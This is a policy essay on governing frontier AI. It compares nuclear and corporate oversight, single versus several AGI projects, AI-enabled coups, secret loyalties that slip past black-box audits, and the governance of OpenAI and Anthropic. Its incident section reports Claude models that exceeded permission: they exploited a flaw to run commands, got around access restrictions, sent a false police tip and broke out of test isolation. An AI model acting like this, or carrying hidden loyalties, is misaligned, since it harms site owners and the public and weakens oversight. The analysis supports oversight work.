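Economists can test the effect of ownership more directly in nuclear power. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of America's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Most of the previous owners were also private, but regulators had set their prices to cover costs. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

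*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that were not. This comparison removes nationwide trends, such as improving equipment, and Hausman also adjusted for reactor size and technology. Fires, serious enforcement actions and malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes became less frequent at the sold reactors, and workers received less radiation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare. An earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the better safety record did not come from running the reactors less.

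Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because every shutdown cost them money. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million in sales for each day it stands idle. An inspector who can close the reactor therefore makes shortcuts riskier for the owner. The shortcut in the earlier example saved 10, but if it also brought a 50% chance of a shutdown costing 30, the owner would lose 5 on average by taking it.

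Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the evidence on unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller improvement that was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in the same volume of the journal. The claim that the sales improved safety is therefore in doubt, but neither side concluded that the sales made it worse.

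The study cannot measure the most important risk, a meltdown. Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, since the law limits how much an owner must pay after a disaster. An owner about to close a reactor for good might skip repairs. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model under the FRONTIER Act could encourage care as the nuclear regulator's does, but only if evaluators can recognise a dangerous model as reliably as inspectors recognise a faulty reactor.

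### Inspection, publication and liability

Across these cases, outside scrutiny seems to have mattered more than ownership. Hanford's owner never changed, but its emissions fell sharply after the Commission's panel reviewed the site. The end of the wartime rush also helped. The makers of leaded petrol stayed private, but the harm fell once independent research led to regulation. Nearly half the reactors changed owners while the same regulator inspected them, and their safety did not clearly get worse. A handful of cases cannot show how much more scrutiny mattered than ownership. They are also cases that somebody eventually exposed, and states may have hidden others more successfully.

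Freedom to publish makes both inspection and liability more effective. Hanford's scientists measured the contamination and helped reduce it, but they could not warn the people who ate the fish. The threat of lawsuits can make a builder more careful, but because victims cannot sue over harm they do not know about, it also gives the builder a reason to hide evidence, as the Atomic Energy Commission did after the plutonium injections.

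Ownership still affects how easily a developer can escape scrutiny. A state can classify its records, decide which inspectors to admit and make it a crime to reveal what they find. A company can use trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, but it usually needs the government's help, or at least its indifference, to hide a serious hazard for decades. Independent inspectors and whistleblowers would therefore need stronger protection at a nationalised AI developer than at a private one.

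Employees at a contractor-operated laboratory would also need protection when they raise safety concerns. Congress's audit office, the GAO (2016), examined how the Department of Energy dealt with contractors whose employees had raised such concerns. Department officials described cases in which they did little or nothing about intimidation. In another case, a contractor dismissed an employee, allegedly because she had cooperated with the auditors.

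Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a weapon's design or a model's weights could cause the harm that inspectors are trying to prevent. The Advisory Committee distinguished between hiding that a risk existed, hiding the purpose of the work and hiding how the work was done. A government could announce that a model had escaped its controls, and tell hospitals and power companies what to look for, without revealing how it escaped. At Hanford, officials could have closed the worst stretches of the river to fishing without publishing figures that revealed how much plutonium they were making.

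## Abuse of power by a state project or by companies

A builder of very capable AI could deliberately use a system that works as intended to take power from everyone else, whereas the managers of Hanford and the makers of leaded petrol did not set out to hurt anyone. People who fear a state project point out that governments already have soldiers, police and the power to tax, and that they have misused such powers before, as the Senate's Church Committee found in the 1970s when it investigated American intelligence agencies. People who fear companies answer that voters can at least remove a president, but not a chief executive.

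Private companies have also ruled people. The East India Company, owned by shareholders, kept its own army and governed much of India until the British government took over in 1858. AI companies today have no armies, so to rule as it did, one would have to gain control of the state's forces or build something that could overpower them.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single AGI project with several competing ones. It uses "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader, and "Western" to mean mostly American. LessWrong readers debated the analysis at length under a post of the same title, and some of its authors replied.

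A single Western project would have no domestic rival to beat, so it could spend longer on safety. Forethought expects only a modest gain from this. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Rivals can also improve one another's behaviour by examining each other's models or publishing safety research to look more responsible.

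Merging America's projects could help or hurt it in the race with China. Pooling America's computing power might lengthen its lead and so make a pause easier. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And a government that had defended the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to stop for tests.

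A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to attack, and the government would probably give it the best protection available, but it would also be a more tempting target. If three laboratories with 100 employees each became a national project with 1,000, spies would have more people to approach. Forethought concluded that a merger would be more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which is skilled at stealing secrets and would have more reason to try.

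A critic on LessWrong used invented numbers to argue that spies could steal more easily from several projects than from one. In the example, spies have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. With three projects, they would have to divide their efforts, so their chance against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of breaking into at least one would be 70%. This assumes that the defences fail independently and that each of the three models is as valuable as the single project's. One of the authors replied that the defences only have to be good enough, and expected the government to be able to protect two to five projects to a high standard.

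The two arrangements differ most clearly in how they distribute power. A single project would have more resources than any one company and no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also lose the commercial reason to sell its best models widely, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. It would be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

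Forethought called the question very unclear but tentatively judged a merger harmful. It was unsure whether a merger would reduce racing or improve security, but much more confident that it would concentrate power further. It had seen no plan that would reliably stop the merged project from ignoring its own checks once it became powerful enough. The judgement also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Forethought put that chance below 10%, and someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer developers. Forethought would also change its mind if the government could secure only one project, or if regulation could not restrain several.

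### Would more projects mean more disasters?

Another argument on LessWrong is that building AGI is like drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are systems that do what people want and others are systems that don't. A single bad one could be catastrophic, because destroying things is easier than protecting them. If each project carries an independent 5% risk of disaster, the total risk is 5% with one project, about 14% with three and about 26% with six.

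These figures exaggerate the difference if all the companies use similar training methods, because their models would tend to fail together. If six projects always failed at the same time, the risk would still be 5%. A single project that trained six generations of models would also take the risk six times. The number of risky models matters more than the number of organisations, although one organisation could more easily decide to stop.

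One author replied that good results spread as well as bad ones. If one careful company found a way to control advanced AI at a reasonable cost, its competitors could no longer claim that safety was unaffordable. The critic doubted that a company would give away such a valuable secret, and later pointed out that customers had kept using capable models that blatantly lied to them. A participant who appears to be one of the authors accepted this as a small point against relying on the market. This participant had also become more worried about racing, and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

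Some readers thought a merger would greatly slow AI progress. One of them, apparently the researcher John Wentworth, cited nuclear fusion, where many projects were making progress in the 1960s until supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the public money. Another reader replied that fusion also had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so research may have become centralised because the problem was hard.

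People who want more time for safety research would welcome slower progress. But one author objected that bureaucracy slows work indiscriminately and makes an organisation less competent, which could harm safety research too. Some people want a single project because they expect it to speed up progress and help beat China, while others want one because they expect it to slow progress down.

Who is in charge might matter more than how many projects there are. One participant stopped weighing the advantages of a national project after concluding that President Trump would put someone in charge who did not care about the dangers.

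### How a small group could seize power

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people. When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants refused to carry out their orders, workers went on strike, and the new government collapsed within a week. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

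Leaders have to persuade or frighten human soldiers and officials into breaking the law, but AI systems could follow the orders of whoever led their institution. A leader with enough of these systems would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate. This danger is greater in a state, which has armed forces and ministries to automate. A company has no soldiers, but it could use AI to replace employees who might have resigned or warned the press. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers should build systems that refuse to help anyone, including the head of the institution that owns them, seize power unlawfully.

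A model could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden bias towards the interests of its developers or some other small group. A government might use such a model in its ministries or armed forces without knowing about the bias. At present the danger is greater in companies, because they train the models that governments buy. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that a sudden jump in capabilities could put executives under unprecedented temptation to build in secret loyalties, and cites the emissions fraud at Volkswagen, whose cars ran more cleanly when their software detected a test. If a state took over all the training, the danger would move to the state project. Forethought thinks a secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide there, because fewer independent experts could look for it.

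*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested audits on models built to have secret loyalties. Audits that could only query the finished model mostly missed the loyalties, while checks of the training data were much more reliable. A state that buys a model therefore has good reason to ask for access to its training records as well.

Exclusive access is the other danger Davidson and colleagues describe. A small group with much better AI than anyone else could use it to plan, hack or design weapons. A single state project could most easily keep its best model to itself. A private company has to sell something, but it could sell a weaker model and keep the strongest for its own use.

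A head of state and a company executive working together may be the most dangerous combination, since one controls the armed forces and the other controls the model. One reply to the coups report argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system might then take power for itself instead.

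A leader already in office may not need a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control, describes a consolidation of power as probably more plausible than a coup. That makes the state the greater worry in the near term, because an elected leader can start automating the police or the tax office through lawful orders.

### What companies can do within the law

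Some large AI companies already have shares with extra votes, like those in Bostrom's model. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Other shareholders can object or sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders.

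Companies can use their profits to influence the people who regulate them. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Companies also give lawmakers draft bills, as Anthropic did.

Forethought suggests that a single project's rules could bar it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. Congress could impose such limits on a state-owned project far more easily than on private companies, because the US Constitution protects companies' political speech. However, private companies often lobby against one another, so lawmakers hear from more than one side.

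A company gains another kind of power when it supplies a state with something the state cannot replace. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to activate Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation of the war. Ukraine had no equivalent service, so the owner of a foreign company was able to limit what Ukraine's armed forces could do.

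AI could create the same dependence in many more parts of government. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* objects that companies choose, without clear rules or democratic accountability, who may use their most capable models. It argues that a state is not fully sovereign if it needs privileged access to an American company's system to defend its own networks. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that a state's leader gains capacity from AI but comes to depend on AI agents and their providers.

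How much power a supplier gains depends on how quickly the state could replace it. A ministry that can switch to another model within a week has little to fear from one company. But if the ministry has dismissed the staff who used to do the work and built its systems around one model, it may have to accept whatever terms the company sets. Foreign governments are in an even weaker position, because the US government can also cut off their access, as it did with Fable 5.

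A supplier's refusal can also protect the public. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic used its position as a supplier to defend limits on military use of its AI. People could call this an abuse of private power or a useful check, depending on whether they trusted the government on that question.

### Seven safety features for a state project

If a government centralises AGI development, it could build restraints into the project from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features, without taking a position on whether to centralise. They mainly address accidents, loss of control and misuse, and the paper explicitly leaves the concentration of power outside its scope. Several of the features could still restrain the people in charge of the project.

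| Feature | Abuse it could limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports and a channel for dissent | Managers hiding a danger or silencing staff | The audit team, with legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Emergency pauses | Managers continuing a dangerous training run | Technical staff at first, then the board; the president could also order a halt |
| Expert board | A leader training or using a more powerful model without approval | A civilian board with legal powers from Congress |
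| Audit and risk monitoring | Managers breaking safety rules or understating risks | A special inspector general and a separate risk team |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Officials exaggerating a rival's progress, or insiders attempting a coup | An office in the Defense Department |
| Research on verification | A government secretly breaking a treaty that limits AI | A national laboratory would develop the methods; the treaty's members would use them |
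| Limits on automated research | Leaders giving AI systems more authority than people can supervise | The safety teams, under limits that the board approves |

The board would have the most power. A supermajority of its members would have to approve each new stage, including the start of training, the first use of a model inside the project and any expansion of the model's access to other systems. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the appointment rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. If a supermajority on a board of five meant four votes, one party could not approve a new stage alone.

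But the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would leave decisions about the model's strategic use to others, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. A reliable, well-tested model might therefore pass every safety check even if a president wanted to use it to spy on political opponents.

Employees could expose some abuses that the board had no authority to stop. Any worried member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. A panel outside the employee's chain of command would hear complaints, and a representative could speak for an employee who wanted to remain anonymous. Existing law protects contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger may be hard to prove for a new kind of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse would consider protecting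 anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

Automation could make these protections less useful. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer employees could notice a problem or refuse an order. Work that went 30 times faster might also need 30 times as many hours of human review, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a firm limit on how much the work is sped up.

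Several of the enforcers would belong to the executive branch, which is a serious weakness if the abuse comes from the top. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. The Defense Department's plan for responding to an internal coup might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but would be of little use if the plotters included the troops' commanders. The seven features would restrain a project's managers much better than a president.

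### Can several companies divide power under one government?

Forethought's case against merging AGI projects assumes that separate companies would remain separate centres of power. One reader on LessWrong expected the US government to take control of the projects without merging them, through emergency powers, new laws or an official's request to be kept informed. Another argued that regulation strict enough to prevent racing would amount to centralisation. An author replied that a regulator that approves training runs is different from one project with sole control of the technology. That difference is smaller if the government can also order companies to supply it, rather than only refuse approval.

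Having several companies protects against some abuses and not others. Suppose there are five companies, each with an independent 40% chance of obeying an improper order. A government that wants a tool for spying on its opponents needs only one willing company, and has a 92% chance of finding one, compared with 40% if there were only one company. But a government that wants to deny its opponents any capable AI needs all five to obey, and the chance of that is about 1%.

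These numbers are invented, and the 1% depends on the companies deciding independently. If one official could threaten all five with the loss of their contracts, chips or permission to release models, they might all give in together, and the chance could rise towards 40%. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* states more generally that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every route by which a country could recover from an attempt to seize control. If five companies rent computers from the same cloud provider, anyone who controls that provider can close all five apparently separate routes.

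The directive against Fable 5 is some evidence that control of AI is really divided among companies, because the government removed one company's models while competitors' models remained on sale. It doesn't show whether the government could have stopped all of them at once. Forethought proposes ways to preserve this division, such as making the leading developer sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Congress, the courts and the press could then still get capable AI if one company sided with a president. But selling weights to more companies would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

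## Can a company's own governance restrain it?

Dividing frontier AI among several companies limits abuse only if some of them will refuse an improper order or give up a dangerous profit. Managers can always choose to do that, so a company's governance matters when they want to obey the order or take the profit. Someone else inside the company must then be able to stop them, and that decision must hold despite opposition from everyone who would lose money.

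### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to weigh this purpose against profit could lead some investors to value the shares less.

This legal form protects directors who want to sacrifice some profit, but it hardly forces them to, because they decide how to balance profit against other goals. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Since 2020, a simple majority of shareholders' votes has been enough to drop the status. Elon Musk's xAI had dropped it by May 2024, but this wasn't widely known until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

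### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control, and investors had no vote on its members. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

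A law firm that investigated for OpenAI later concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore did not test whether a board would stop a dangerous model, but it showed that these directors could not use their full legal power against a manager whom staff and investors wanted to keep. They could have refused to back down, but they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.

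### The conditions on OpenAI's conversion

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return set off the company's effort to restructure. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general had a say because she represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

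Delaware announced on 28 October 2025 that it would not object, on several conditions. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

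OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety and security. The California Department of Justice (2025) had this rule written into the company's founding certificate. The rule is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law. If a risky release would bring in $2 billion, directors of most public benefit companies could weigh that money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the money. They could still argue that delaying the release would harm the mission by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

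The foundation is less independent than these rules suggest. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. The others can sit on both boards and so supervise themselves. The foundation also has a financial stake in the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it would own around a quarter of the business. At the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was seeking in autumn 2026, that stake would be worth about $350 billion. If halting a model cut the valuation by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $35 billion on paper. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

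The attorneys general have kept some power to protect the arrangement. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the foundation must give them 21 days' notice before any restriction of its governance rights, and that they can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. It adds that foundation directors must report to them twice a year on progress towards the mission, and senior people at the company every quarter.

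Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to undo the conversion in court. NPR reported that he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the foundation, Altman removed and the for-profit company dismantled. In May 2026 a jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted that the case ended before jurors considered whether the founders had misused his donations or broken their promises. The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public but did not establish that the conversion was proper.

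### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic gave people with no financial stake in the company the power to choose directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, holds a special class of shares for this purpose, and the number of directors it can elect grew in stages from one to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. In 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

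A board majority can dismiss a chief executive or stop a release, so the trust could in principle restrain the company. But Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If the threshold were 80%, for example, shareholders with just over 20% of the votes could block such a change, and would therefore decide whether the trust survived a serious dispute.

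This made the terms of Anthropic's share offering important. The company filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. Before the public version appeared, PitchBook (2026) listed three open questions about the company's governance, including whether extra votes would give the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei control and whether the trust would keep its status. Founders with extra votes could shield the trust from outside investors, but they could also more easily gather the votes to override it.

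According to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its public offering. In its prospectus, the company warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Securities law gives investors a claim if a prospectus misleads them, so going public made it riskier for Anthropic to hide such dangers. But it does not stop a company from taking risks it has disclosed.

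The offering also made hundreds of employees worth more than $100 million each, according to Kornbluh. If directors chosen by the trust halted an important model and the shares fell by a fifth, an employee with $100 million in shares would lose $20 million. OpenAI's staff had a similar reason to oppose their board in 2023, though they had much less money at stake. Some of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety mission and might support a halt anyway, but nobody has yet seen how they would act.

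The trust has also left at least one milder power unused. It could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models, but it had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### A safety policy that the company can rewrite

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company promised to pause if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, but did not need the trustees' agreement.

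In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause automatically, arguing that pausing would not make anyone safer if less careful developers carried on. The argument is serious, but Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise. By 2026 the promise had also become harder to keep, because the company had far more revenue to lose and its models were closer to the thresholds.

The revised policy relies more on explanation. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report arguing that its models are acceptably safe. Outsiders review some of these arguments. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. According to METR, that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

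### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. The next month, six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

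The terms have improved since METR's earlier work at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked only for minor changes.

| | METR's review of the August report | METR at Anthropic under the October terms | OpenAI's four assessors |
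|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company's internal risk report | Similar to an employee's | Limited to the scope each group agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic cannot veto it | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any part | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Anthropic's other evaluators, who include the consultancy Accenture, get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

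These evaluators have found faults. METR's *Updates* describes three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and both tests revealed new weaknesses. OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but it now monitors all runs involving its most capable models. An employee could have pointed out the same gap, but would have had less freedom to publish it.

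Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Unlike a bank supervisor, which has powers from the state, METR relies on access that Anthropic can withdraw whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

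Money is less of a problem. METR did not charge Anthropic for its work, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This makes it more financially independent than the Gujarat auditors, who relied on fees from the factories they inspected. But METR still needs the companies to give it access.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's largest investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could move from a manageable model to a dangerous one before outsiders noticed. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time workers studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR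 neither requested nor received access to the company's unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the increase and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

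Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, and publishing them might well make the race more dangerous, but Anthropic also decided which details posed that risk. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and where they mattered, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

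METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the August risk report, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

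The distinction mattered because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy was "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post on the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report therefore understated the acceleration, and may have been wrong to claim that the company was still below the threshold.

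This definition leaves the company a lot of room. If research doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, which is below the threshold. But AI was already helping researchers before October 2025, so a comparison with unassisted research would give a higher number. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy together and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

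Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that the threshold had been met. The policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, and the company said it based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This let Anthropic declare the threshold met without saying whether it had already crossed it in August.

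The declaration did not stop the share offering. Anthropic's 2023 promise would have required it to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, but the company had removed that rule nine months earlier. METR's work probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying it was below the threshold, although the company may have been about to change its position anyway. Either way, the main result was better information for investors and the public.

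### Reporting incidents

Companies can also restrain themselves by publicly admitting mistakes, since the embarrassment gives managers a reason to prevent more. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites without permission. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

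In July a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had reason to want a warning within days, because a false tip about a murder could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Anthropic chose when to publish, what to leave out and how to describe the harm.

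Slow detection may be a bigger problem than reluctance to publish, because a company that honestly promises to report every incident can still miss many if nobody is looking for them. *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* (McCann, 2026) reports that in April three Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated, and that Anthropic did not identify the incidents until months later. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had kept the network logs from these tests and who was responsible for reading them. The office said Anthropic had not answered this the first time.

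Anthropic invited METR to investigate the April break-ins. According to Anthropic, the agreement allowed METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. It ran for eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension.

### Has any of this stopped a profitable plan?

The best candidate for a case of internal governance restraining a company is at OpenAI. After one of its internal research models was involved in hacking the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated the model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to Casar's office. Delaying such a run is expensive for a company in a close race. If the foundation's safety committee ordered the delay, it would be the first known case of the committee overriding a commercial plan. If managers chose the delay themselves, under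 pressure from Congress and the press, it is evidence that they can act responsibly, but it doesn't show that anyone inside the company could have forced them to.

Anthropic's most costly known act of restraint also came from its managers, without the trust having to force it. They refused to give the Pentagon unlimited use of the company's models, and accepted a threat to its business rather than change its contract. A different chief executive could have agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and the trust's directors would then have had to decide whether to intervene.

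The devices also differ in how easily a company can undo them. Anthropic's board rewrote the safety policy without needing anyone's permission. Either company can decline to renew its evaluators' access. Removing the trust's powers takes a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders, which is an obstacle if the founders or other supporters hold enough votes to block it. OpenAI's foundation has the strongest legal protection, because officials who own no shares must receive notice of any attempt to weaken it and can sue.

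Legal protection did not help OpenAI's directors in 2023, because their opponents threatened to leave rather than sue. A board that wanted to halt a dangerous model today would face richer employees and larger investors. It would have a better chance if it could show them evidence from an outside evaluator. It would also help if rival companies were under the same restriction, so that staff who left could not build the model elsewhere.

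## Can legislatures and agencies oversee what they depend on?

Only a government can impose the same restriction on every AI developer, but governments want the technology too. Officials who rely on AI to defend the country may be reluctant to slow its development, whether companies or the state build it. The United States faced this problem with nuclear technology, which Congress put entirely under government control in 1946 and then supervised unusually closely.

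### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The War Department wanted a powerful commission with strong military influence to run the atomic programme. President Truman endorsed the department's bill, then privately withdrew his support because it severely limited his power to remove the people in charge. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency whose five members the president could dismiss.

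The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred companies from using atomic energy commercially. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call the result a virtual government monopoly. The Act also made almost all information about making bombs, producing their fuel or generating atomic power secret until the Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it, whereas a document is ordinarily public unless an official decides to classify it.

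Congress had to supervise the Atomic Energy Commission even though most members of Congress could not see the agency's secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce described many colleagues as torn between distaste for the Commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security. The Act that established the Commission also created a congressional body to oversee it, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house.

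### A committee with unusual powers

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains how the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and it sent the same text to both houses. If the houses still disagreed, its members negotiated the compromise. It had about 20 staff, when most committees could hire four professionals and six clerks.

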